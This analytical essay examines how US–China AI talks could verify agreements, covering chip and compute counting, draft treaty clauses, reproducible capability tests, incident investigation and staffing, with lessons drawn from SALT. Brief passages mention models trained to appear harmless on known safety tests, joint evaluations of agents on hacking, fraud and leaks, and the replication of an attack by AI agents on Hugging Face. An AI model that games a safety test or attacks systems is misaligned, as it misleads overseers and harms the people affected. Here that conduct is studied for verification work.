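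They modelled the body on talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries' defence ministries signed in 1998. In these talks, officers discuss dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and each see some practical or strategic value in taking part.

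The comparison is weaker because private companies run most of the AI systems in question, while naval officers command the ships whose behaviour they discuss. An intrusion may also go unnoticed for weeks, whereas both crews know when two ships come too close. The first difference is a good reason to include people from industry, although a company might be reluctant to describe a failure in front of its foreign competitors.

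Brookings, a research institute in Washington, has suggested starting with modest ties between experts at the two countries' agencies. They could compare terms, explain published rules and learn whom to call. Such contacts would need little political approval because the experts could decide almost nothing for their governments. An engineer at CAISI who already knew her Chinese counterpart could also judge more quickly whether a puzzling message was serious. But informal ties depend on particular people, and a change of job or a travel ban could end them. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told the Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", which may explain the preference for modest ties.

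The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, has proposed a working group on testing. This proposal is the closest to what Bessent said he expected from the dialogue. The group could settle technical matters such as which dangers to test for, how to report results and whether two laboratories had run comparable tests. To check their progress, the two sides could each test the same publicly available model and compare results.

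A testing group would also have to be careful about what it shared. A test for dangerous knowledge of biology needs questions whose answers are dangerous, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well on them or to appear harmless. The experts could agree on a common format for results without sharing the most sensitive questions, but then each government would have to accept some of the other's results on trust.

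None of the three proposals would by itself require a developer to do anything. Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the next step should be to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments agreed on such duties, a testing group's findings could help carry them out, as the 1974 dismantling procedures did for an earlier obligation.

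### The objection that talks produce only more talks

Critics of all these proposals can point out that the Geneva meeting led to no second round and that the 2026 arrangements have so far produced no public definition of an incident. CBS News reported that the September summit had no major breakthroughs. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the main message of the Shenzhen meeting was "Let's just keep talking". China can also benefit from a dialogue that restrains American measures while it lasts, and the United States can use one to answer critics who want stricter rules at home.

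The history of the maritime talks strengthens this objection. The talks did not prevent the April 2001 collision near Hainan between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft, which killed the Chinese pilot. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two sides resumed them only in April 2024. For those twenty months the officers had no meeting in which to discuss close encounters, though the risk remained. An AI dialogue attached to the trade negotiations could stop just as suddenly over tariffs or chips, and the current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027.

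Supporters reply that talks can be useful even without an agreement. Chow reported that former American officials believe safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a real benefit, but it could also make Chinese experts say less, since an American who is there to learn about their vulnerabilities is partly collecting intelligence. According to CBS News, analysts also valued the September agreements for setting up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

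A working group's usefulness would depend largely on whether it had a specific text to finish. The SCC took until 1974 to produce its first dismantling procedures, so a few months without results on AI prove little. An AI group would have no treaty duty to work from, but it could begin with a one-page form for reporting an incident. Officials would need to agree on only a few entries, such as the time, the affected systems, whether the activity was continuing and whom to contact. They could then test the form in an exercise with an invented intrusion to see whether the people at each end understood it.

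## What an AI working group would have to define, with a worked example

Researchers who have tried to design an AI agreement offer the best guide to what American and Chinese experts would have to define. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for one country to check what another is doing with its AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and describes six largely independent kinds of evidence, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty.

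Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft would ban training runs smaller than some that companies had completed by 2025, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is still useful to anyone designing a more modest agreement, because they had to turn a general aim into definitions and mark what they could not settle. They left the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, along with the list of chip-making equipment to control and the details of monitoring a training run. The ABM Treaty had similarly left its dismantling procedures open.

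The draft would give most of this work to a Coalition Technical Body, with separate divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use, controlling research, collecting information and reviewing models. This body would be much stronger than an SCC working group. It could order a developer to pause a training run, and its director could immediately change some limits for up to thirty days. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and each could veto the body's decisions. An ordinary working group would have none of these powers but would have to work through the same definitions.

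### Which experts for which questions

The questions fall into four groups:

| Subject | What experts would have to define | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and sites | Which chips count, how to compare different chips, and how many in one place make a site open to inspection | Hardware engineers |
| Training compute | Which operations count towards a limit, and what records prove the total | Machine-learning engineers for the counting rule, hardware engineers for the evidence |
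| Capabilities | Which tests, settings and scores show that a model can do something dangerous | Machine-learning researchers, with specialists in the danger concerned |
| Incidents | Which records show what an AI system did, and on whose instructions | Cybersecurity specialists and machine-learning engineers |

Baker and colleagues similarly label the unsolved problems of verification as hardware, computer science or organisational. Designing a device to record the traffic between chips is mainly a hardware problem. Working out from that traffic whether the chips did only what their owner declared is mainly a machine-learning problem.

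Hardware engineers and machine-learning engineers would probably have to work together to draft the rule for counting training compute, because the task would be hard to divide between two separate groups. A hardware engineer can say how fast a chip works but may not know why a company's software performs the same calculation twice. A machine-learning engineer would know that, but could not tell whether somebody had tampered with the meter.

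### Counting chips and sites

A count of chips needs a common unit, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Scher and colleagues use Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. They multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so a chip that scores 31,648 counts as two H100s. The H100's score hardly changes at 8 bits, because it works about twice as fast on numbers half as long.

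The draft would require countries to declare any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, and to keep it in a monitored facility. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a task. Three servers with eight H100s each would exceed the threshold if they were in one building. The draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s, meant to prevent covert training spread across many small groups of chips.

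Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. A much higher limit would make covert training easier, and a lower one would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

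Experts would still have to decide some awkward cases, such as two servers in neighbouring buildings with no cable between them. The draft does settle the status of broken chips, which count as working chips until officials certify their destruction. Their owner may not destroy them without supervision. A rule like this would avoid much of the argument that Russia and the United States had over disabled launch tubes, but it would give the owner less flexibility.

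To confirm the declared numbers, inspectors could visit sites, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart also describe a way for chips to prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond cannot be more than 150 km away. The chip identifies itself with a secret number called a private key. Anyone who extracted the key could answer in the chip's place from somewhere else, so hardware security experts would have to judge how difficult the key is to extract.

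### One training run with two totals

Suppose that an agreement limits the training of any model to 10²⁶ operations. A company trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips average 40 per cent of their peak speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data. The total is

chips × peak speed × share of peak × seconds = 20,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵.

The run is legal if the company uses 16-bit numbers. But it could use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let each chip work about twice as fast. The same chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and break the limit.

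| | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip (operations per second) | 989 trillion | About 1,980 trillion |
| Total after 90 days at 40% of peak | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Days needed to reach the limit | 146 | 73 |
| Share of peak that would reach the limit in 90 days | 65% | 33% |

A negotiator could reasonably propose counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. The 8-bit run would then count as 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations and be legal. The argument is that less precise arithmetic can produce a worse model. In one experiment in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), switching a small model's training to 8 bits lowered its average test scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, depending on how the researchers scaled the numbers.

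The same result also shows the weakness of a fixed discount. If the loss depends on technique, engineers can reduce it, and the discount would then become a loophole. The 8-bit run also processes twice as much training data in the same time. Scher and colleagues avoid the discount by counting the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, while a 32-bit operation would presumably count as two.

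National interests could also influence the counting rule. A country whose chips ran no faster with 8-bit numbers would lose nothing from a rule that counted 8-bit operations in full, because it would constrain only the other side. Experts in both delegations would probably notice this before their governments did.

A single run can also mix formats. The experiments on 8-bit training included a method that generates text with 8-bit numbers and updates the model with 16-bit ones. If the company in the example ran both formats at 40 per cent of peak, it would exceed the limit once it used 8-bit numbers more than about 63 per cent of the time. Its records would have to show when it used each format.

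### Counting from the model instead of the chips

Machine-learning engineers usually estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of text it trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard rule that training takes about 6*NT* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) used for each token, and *T* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed in training. Running the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2*NT* operations in total. Working backwards to calculate corrections to the parameters takes about another 4*NT*. A model with 500 billion parameters that trained on 20.5 trillion tokens would have used 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2.05 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

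This estimate can differ from the number of operations the chips performed. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. If it repeats the whole forward calculation, the chips perform about 8*NT* operations, a third more than the estimate. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) cautions that its compute figures do not exactly measure what the hardware executed. Those figures are adequate for comparing two training methods in one laboratory, but a government would want more reliable ones before accusing another of breaking a treaty.

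### Draft clauses

An illustrative text for the example might read as follows:

1. No party shall permit the training of a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one addition or one multiplication. It counts once if the numbers have 16 bits or fewer, and twice if they have more.
2. The total includes every operation that the chips perform, including repeated ones. It excludes operations that a chip skips.
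3. A model's total includes all training that produced or changed its parameters, at any site and on any date. If a developer combines several models, their totals are added together.
4. After a model reaches the limit, its developer may use up to 10²⁴ further operations over the model's lifetime to correct faults, and shall report each use.
5. In reinforcement learning, the total includes the operations used to generate and score the model's attempts, whether or not the developer trains on them.
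6. If a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, the total includes the operations used to generate those outputs. The developer shall identify the other model and report its total.
7. If a developer's records do not show the numerical format or the speed of the chips, the parties shall assume 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed.

The third clause covers split runs and most fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Without it, the company in the example could stop its 8-bit run on day 72, at about 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and call the remaining 18 days a new run. The company could also divide the work between two sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

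The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues seems weaker on this point. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of a finished model, a tenth of its main limit. But this limit applies to each run, and runs below 10²² operations need no approval. Read literally, the text would let a developer train the same model a hundred times, using just under 10²² operations each time, for a total of almost 10²⁴ without approval. An inspector would probably count this as a single run, but the developer could point to the wording.

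The fourth clause allows for repairs, because a strict total would stop a developer from fixing a dangerous fault in a model that had already reached the limit. The allowance is only 1 per cent of the limit, but experts would still have to define what counts as a fault, since a company could describe almost any improvement as a correction.

Reinforcement learning needs its own rule because the model learns by attempting tasks, and generating those attempts can take more compute than the training that follows. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for each token the model generates and 6 for each token used to update it. It also counts the failed attempts that the researchers discard. If a developer generates five answers of equal length and trains on one, generation takes 10 units of compute and training takes 6. A rule that counted only the training would leave out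 more than 60 per cent of the total.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is harder to handle fairly. If a model with 500 billion parameters generates text to train one with 50 billion, each token takes about 1,000 billion operations to generate and only 300 billion to train on. The sixth clause counts both but leaves out the operations that trained the larger model. Including them would ban distilling even a harmless phone assistant from any model already at the limit. But leaving them out lets a developer transfer much of an old, oversized model's ability to a new one. Requiring the developer to name the older model would at least let the other country know which model to investigate.

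### Proving the total

The last clause in the draft gives developers a reason to keep good records. Without records, the run in the example would count as about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, even if the company had used 16-bit numbers and stayed well below the limit. Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's best achievable speed as an open research problem, so experts could easily disagree about whether half of peak was a fair assumption.

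With records, the parties could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips did, and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that the remaining chip time was too short for a violation. In the example, 20,000 chips run for a total of 43.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of them, the other 4.3 million would allow at most about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations at full 8-bit speed, less than a third of the limit. But a country with ten such sites and the same gap at each would have enough unexplained chip time for three illegal runs. Experts would therefore have to set the permitted gap for each country as a whole.

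To check the register, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the company's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. They would also have to run the sample in the declared numerical format, since rounding affects the results. A mismatch might therefore help them detect that the company had declared the wrong format.

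### Getting the same test result in two laboratories

An agreement could also require developers to test what their models can do. Some national AI institutes have already tried running such tests together, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the network's third joint exercise, which tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and computer hacking. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not take part, though one of the hacking tests used an implementation written by CAISI, a US government center.

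For the hacking tests, the British, European and Australian bodies ran two openly available models on 40 difficult tasks and 79 easier ones. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, with the same tools, randomness setting and limit on the text a model could process. Each body then changed one setting at a time. The choice of test affected the success rate far more than anything else. Different instructions and fewer tools had no significant effect. More randomness worsened one model's performance but hardly affected the other's, perhaps because the two models' remaining settings differed.

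Chance was a larger obstacle to repeating a result. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and the second model did the same on 39. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, two laboratories that each try once will disagree half the time. More attempts reduce the uncertainty, though in this exercise it stopped shrinking after about five.

Experts would also have to choose how to combine the attempts. Suppose a model counts as "capable" of a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If it solves a task half the time, two laboratories will almost always agree. If it solves a task one time in ten, each laboratory has about a 65 per cent chance of seeing a success, so they will disagree on about 45 per cent of such tasks. An average over many attempts would be more stable, but it could hide that an attacker needs to succeed only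 once.

The other tests in the exercise required somebody to judge whether an agent had behaved safely. Seah and colleagues compared two AI judges with human ones. Depending on the language, the first disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the second in 23 to 41 per cent. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter. An American and a Chinese laboratory that used the same automated judge might therefore give the same model different safety scores because they tested it in different languages. The human judges also sometimes disagreed with one another, for example about whether it was acceptable for an agent to send a patient's details to a doctor.

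In this part of the exercise, Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform and the others mostly judged the outputs, so it did not show whether institutes could reproduce one another's results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the previous exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Singapore tested both models in all ten languages, while Kenya judged the answers in Kiswahili but neither chose the models nor repeated the evaluation. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept Kenya's role in tests run by the other, because each would want to run the tests itself.

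To make two runs comparable, a protocol would have to fix the model version, the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the method of judging. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping complete records of an agent's actions and software versions. The protocol would also need a rule on numerical format. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token with the highest score, and when two scores are close, rounding can change the choice and everything that follows. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), 8-bit arithmetic changed choices at score gaps 2.4 to 4.8 times larger than 16-bit arithmetic did. A laboratory that ran a model at 8 bits to save money would therefore be running a slightly different test from one that used 16 bits.

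The laboratories must also be sure they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running it inside a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and checking that the tested model is identical to the one in use. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a capable government.

### Establishing what happened in an incident

After an incident, experts would first need the records of the agents involved. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to provide clarification. If the matter is still unresolved, the Executive Council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed technical sessions, which would be the draft's nearest equivalent to an SCC working group.

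The experts could also try to reproduce the incident under controlled conditions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with 108 replications, including one of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The researchers ran five current models three times in each set-up and counted an incident as reproduced if at least one run caused harm.

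Requiring harm in only one of three runs is a lenient standard. If an agent causes harm in one run out of five, it has a 49 per cent chance of causing harm in at least one of three runs. If experts required harm in at least two of the three, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. One delegation could report that it had reproduced an incident and the other that it had not, even though both had tested the same agent and made no mistakes.

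Access would be another problem. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the replications. Chinese experts studying an incident involving an American model could run into the same filter, and the company might hesitate to remove it for them.

### Whether AI can be measured like a missile

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that verification in nuclear arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. For example, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. Researchers are studying how AI models work internally, but their methods have not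 yet produced evidence that experts in general would accept.

The usual reply is to measure the chips and electricity that AI runs on. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is digital and hard to detect. In response, several of the reviewed works propose controlling chips, much as governments control the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb. The 20,000 H100s in the example can draw about 14 megawatts at full load, before cooling. Inspectors can visit a site of that size, count the chips and read the electricity meter.

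This reply is convincing for chips and sites but less so for training compute. A meter shows that chips are busy, but it does not directly show whether they are using 8-bit numbers or even training a model. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to identify a chip's work from its power use if a government were trying to hide it. One of their more promising ideas would let inspectors partly answer the software question by checking cables. Chips might be wired in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They could still run models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together.

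Capabilities have no such physical trace. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they limit compute instead. American planners also used a substitute when they limited launchers rather than missiles. Compute is a weaker substitute than launchers were because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute.

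Fujimoto and Benz also slightly overstate the contrast with nuclear weapons. START's inspectors relied on a Russian declaration about the SS-18 and confirmed the number of warheads on some other missiles only indirectly. An AI agreement could likewise combine measurements with declarations and accept some remaining doubt.

New instructions cannot add warheads to a missile, but users can discover instructions or tools that make an old AI model much more capable without changing its parameters or using more training compute. The result of a capability test therefore applies only to the combination of model, tools and instructions that the experts tried.

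## Finding and clearing the experts

The SCC's experts were mostly government employees who had studied missiles for years and already had security clearances. An AI commission would find much less of the expertise it needed inside government, so each government would have to decide which outside experts to bring in and how much secret information to share with them.

### Who did the work in the SCC

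Minutes released by the CIA list the eleven people who finished the 1974 dismantling procedures in one night: six serving or retired officers, two interpreters and three other civilians. At 10.30 p.m. on 18 June, the Soviet deputy commissioner, Victor Karpov, telephoned Graybeal to say that word had arrived from Moscow. The commissioners settled the last disputed paragraph before midnight. At 1.45 a.m. seven of the eleven, mostly officers and interpreters, began matching the English and Russian versions of the new passages. The commissioners joined them half an hour later to initial the documents.

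Matching the Russian and English texts was important because both were equally authentic. If their requirements had differed slightly, each government could have followed its own version and accused the other of a breach.

The procedures also required engineering knowledge. At an above-ground launch site, for example, the owner had to make the ground around the launch stand unusable over an area at least 20 metres across. On some older submarines, the missile tubes extended into the fairwater, the streamlined structure above the hull. A shipyard could remove the tubes, the fairwater and the parts of the hull the tubes passed through, then weld in new sections without openings to keep the submarine seaworthy. The minutes give the participants' ranks but not their specialities, so it is unclear whether any of the eleven could have written such rules unaided. Weapons specialists in the two capitals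 probably supplied much of the detail.

The American side could draw on experts from several agencies. The Pentagon had a SALT Task Force, and the CIA had a SALT Support Staff. Officials from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attended the 1979 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The chairman began by asking for confirmation that everyone in the room had the proper clearance, and two officials vouched for the rest.

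Graybeal told the committee that the American delegation also included a senior intelligence officer, representing the head of the CIA, who continually advised the commissioner and his colleagues on how to avoid exposing intelligence sources and methods. Because this officer was present while the delegation worked, the Americans did not have to rely only on a review in Washington before they left.

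Graybeal's career shows where the expertise came from. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Sidney Graybeal* (1998), he recalled joining the CIA in early 1950 as an analyst in its three-person guided-missile branch. He ran the agency's missile and space division during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 1964, after fourteen years working on foreign missiles and space programmes, he moved to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to help prepare for SALT. He became commissioner in 1973 and returned to the CIA in 1976 to run its Office of Strategic Research.

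By the time Graybeal became commissioner, he had spent 23 years working on missiles and the agreements to limit them, all at government expense. He could hardly have gained this experience outside the government, because it depended on secret material such as intercepted Soviet communications, signals from a radar in Turkey and photographs from spy planes. His earlier jobs had required a security clearance, so needing one was no extra hurdle when he changed jobs.

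### Why AI experts would be harder to recruit

Private companies built American missiles, but the government was their main customer and required many of their engineers to hold clearances. AI companies sell mostly to the public and to other businesses, and most of their engineers have never needed a clearance. The engineers learn to train large models by doing it, on equipment that few government offices have, so an official who has only read about training runs may not know which records a company could easily falsify.

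Citizenship is another obstacle. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, with narrow exceptions for particular tasks, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals. Some of the most useful people would probably be the hardest to clear. A researcher who grew up in China and has former classmates at Chinese laboratories could explain how those laboratories work, but an investigator would see those ties as a risk.

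Lower pay and a lack of recognition would put off others. A leading AI company can offer an experienced researcher several times a federal salary, often partly in shares. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the SCC's staff had worked hard knowing they could receive no public credit, and called the commission a "silent service". Career officers and intelligence analysts are used to this, but academic researchers depend on publishing. A cleared American may have to report foreign travel and submit writing on related subjects for official review.

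An investigation for access to top-secret information also commonly takes many months. If it took nine, an engineer on a one-year loan from a company could use classified material for only three months. A government could avoid this by starting the investigations before it had an agreement to implement and keeping a reserve of cleared specialists.

China's rules would create different difficulties. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, requires people in secret posts to get approval before leaving the country, and restricts their travel and employment for a period after they leave such a post. Some of the Chinese experts would therefore need permission for every session in Geneva, and a ministry that disliked the talks could delay them by withholding permission. A young researcher might also refuse secret work to stay free to attend conferences abroad.

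Even researchers without secret posts may have trouble travelling. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might disclose confidential information. Meetings in a third country or by video would be easier to arrange, but the authorities would probably worry more about disclosures to a delegation that included an American intelligence officer than about disclosures at a conference.

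### Experts with something to gain

An engineer on loan from an AI company would have a conflict of interest. Under a limit on training compute, for example, a company that trained its models with 8-bit numbers would benefit if the parties counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation. Its engineer might believe this was the better rule, but she would still help her employer by arguing for it. She would also return to the company knowing something about its Chinese competitors, and about its American ones if their engineers had taken part.

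Government experts have interests too. Graybeal told the National Security Archive that in the late 1950s American agencies disagreed about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. The Air Force gave high figures, which he linked to its wish for more funding for its own missiles. The Army gave lower ones, and the CIA and the State Department were in between. He concluded that people who wanted to work in intelligence should join the CIA, because it had no weapons to promote.

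Graybeal was praising his old employer, and the CIA's independence did not make the agency right. The middle estimate still showed the United States falling behind, the supposed "missile gap" of the 1960 election. Satellite photographs of the Soviet Union showed almost no intercontinental missiles in place apart from six launchers at one test range. The analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could produce because they had little evidence of what the Soviets had deployed. An AI group without company engineers could make a similar mistake by judging a Chinese laboratory from the number of chips it could have bought.

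Graybeal also warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the CIA must not get a reputation for supporting or opposing SALT, because nobody would then trust its judgements about Soviet conduct. An engineer whose employer was lobbying over an AI agreement would face the same distrust from the start, however careful her work was.

American law already limits whom agencies can borrow and what those people can work on. Federal agencies usually borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers universities, other non-profit organisations and federally funded laboratories, but not ordinary companies. A company's engineer would have to be appointed another way, for example as a special government employee, a temporary post meant for people who work no more than 130 days in a year. Federal law also forbids employees to take part in decisions that affect their own financial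 interests unless they obtain a waiver. An engineer with shares in an AI company would have to sell them, obtain a waiver or stay out of many of the discussions the government wanted her for.

A ban on people with industry ties would go too far. It would not have applied to Graybeal, but only because he worked in government before he went into industry. When he testified about the SCC in 1979, he had left government and was working for a private company, System Planning Corporation. The AI engineer, by contrast, would know throughout the talks which company she was going back to.

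### Four sources of staff

No government has staffed an AI commission, so the comparison below is an inference from how each group works now.

| | Technical knowledge | Whom they answer to | Main conflict of interest | How soon they could start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career officials | Strong on agreements and intelligence, often weaker on how companies train models | Their agency | Rivalry between agencies | At once, if already cleared |
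| National laboratory staff | Strong on large computers and weapons dangers, weaker on commercial models | Their laboratory and the department that funds it | The laboratory may want the work | Soon, since many hold clearances |
| Company secondees | Strongest on current training and testing | The government for now, their employer later | Their employer gains or loses from the rules | After months of clearance |
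| Academics on call | Strong on published methods, with uneven access to the largest models | Their university | Grants, consulting work and the wish to publish | Within days on unclassified questions |

The national laboratories look like the best source for a permanent team. Their weapons scientists already do technical work in secret, and the laboratories run some of the world's largest computers. The team would still need help from people who had recently trained a commercial model, because practices such as mixing numerical formats change quickly.

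Companies could supply that help without joining the delegation. The SCC's regulations allowed each side to invite any advisers and experts it thought necessary for a particular meeting. Under a similar rule, an American commissioner could bring in an engineer for one afternoon to explain how a data centre records its chips' work, then continue without her. She would learn less about the other side's position, and her employer would have less influence over the result. The commissioner could also ask engineers from two competing companies the same question. If their answers matched, he would have less reason to suspect that either engineer was protecting an employer.

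Drafting, however, would take more than one afternoon. Drafters have to check how each clause affects the others, and someone who saw only one clause could miss a loophole elsewhere. The permanent team would therefore need at least one or two members with recent experience of training models, even if it took a year to clear them and settle their finances.

### Clearing everyone or only a few

The simplest arrangement would be to clear every expert to the same level. Any of them could then see the evidence behind a question and point out what was missing. But the group would exclude most foreign nationals and anyone unwilling to accept the restrictions, and it would grow only as fast as investigators could process applications. More people would also know the secrets.

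In a two-tier arrangement, a small cleared team would hold the intelligence and turn its problems into questions that reveal as little of the intelligence as possible, which intelligence agencies call sanitising. A wider pool of company engineers, academics and foreign nationals would answer the questions.

Graybeal did something similar in the Cuban missile crisis. In another part of his National Security Archive interview, he said that information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, was essential to his answers to President Kennedy's questions. Only the President and a few others knew who the spy was, so Graybeal did not name Penkovsky or explain where the information came from, and the others at the meeting could use his conclusion without knowing the source.

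The officials in that meeting needed an answer, but the wider pool in an AI commission would have to work one out, and missing context would do more harm to that work. Suppose an informant reports that a data centre with 20,000 chips is secretly training a model, although its owner has declared that it only runs finished models for users. The cleared team could ask outside engineers how electricity use differs between the two activities, without mentioning the informant or the country. If the team left out that the chips were in groups of 128 with very slow connections between the groups, the engineers might describe signs of a large training run that the site could not carry out efficiently. If the team included that detail, someone who knew the industry might recognise the site.

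The cleared team would therefore need to know enough about machine learning to judge which details an outsider needed. Graybeal drew a related lesson from the missile crisis, that what an analyst does not know is as important as what he knows. An outside engineer who did not know what the team had removed would struggle to judge the limits of her answer.

Sanitising also takes time. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing on the SCC lasted a little over two and a half hours. The administration needed three weeks to return a transcript without the secret passages, and some of the deletions make the surrounding testimony hard to follow. Officials could probably sanitise a short technical question in a day or two, but not during a meeting while the other delegation waited for a reply.

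Some subjects need hardly any sanitising. In 1975 the Soviets asked about 177 disused American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles. The United States explained what had become of each one and sent people to take photographs. Graybeal thought the Soviets probably knew as much about the launchers as the Americans did, since local records showed who had bought the sites and anyone could walk up to them. Much AI work is also public, including research papers and the models that companies release for download. The international testing exercises suggest that experts without clearances could write most of a testing protocol from such material.

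A two-tier arrangement therefore suits AI better than it would have suited the SCC, where nearly everyone with the relevant knowledge already had a clearance. It would work well for general questions about measurement but badly for suspicions about a particular site, because the details engineers need are often secret.

### What the talks could teach the other side

The greatest danger in bringing experts together is that they teach the other country something it can use. Graybeal expected telemetry discussions to be among the most sensitive and dangerous parts of SALT II. He warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about a "slippery slope" on which Americans would reveal what they knew and which data channels they needed.

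The steps are easy to reconstruct, though his published testimony does not spell them out. Suppose an American adviser complained that the Soviets had encrypted a channel the United States needed to check a missile's weight. The Soviets would learn that the Americans had been reading that channel. They might ask why another channel would not do. If the adviser replied that it lacked the right data, he would reveal that the Americans could read that one too. If he refused to answer, the Soviets might guess that the Americans could not read it. Either response would help Soviet engineers decide what to hide in the next test.

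Graybeal thought the Soviets must not be able to use the SCC to learn American methods or how successful American intelligence had been. He considered Soviet uncertainty on this point one of the best deterrents to cheating. He recognised that the American public needed to trust the monitoring, which meant disclosing something about it, but he put the protection of sources first.

At the start of each session, the Soviets had to report how many new submarine launchers they had put to sea. In 1975, CIA analysts predicted that they would report six launchers above the number at which they had to start scrapping older ones, but noted that one more submarine might have begun sea trials. The Soviets reported 23, which the CIA later determined was correct. If the American delegation had announced its figure first, the Soviets would have learned that American monitoring was running behind.

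The order of business protected the Americans because the owner of the weapons gave its figures first, and the other side compared them with its own in private. An AI agreement could use the same order for chips and training runs. The SCC's secret still came out, in a way that rules for the talks could not have prevented. Jack Anderson's 1979 column in an American newspaper, which cited CIA documents, gave the estimate of six, and a CIA official then confirmed it in the hearing.

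Information also came out in conversation. During SALT I, Graybeal recalled, a remark between two advisers led the Americans to expect that new Soviet missiles would probably be larger. It was not an official Soviet statement. The adviser may have made a mistake, or the Soviets may have wanted the Americans to know. The warning was useful, but the United States still failed to get the Soviets to accept a limit on missile size.

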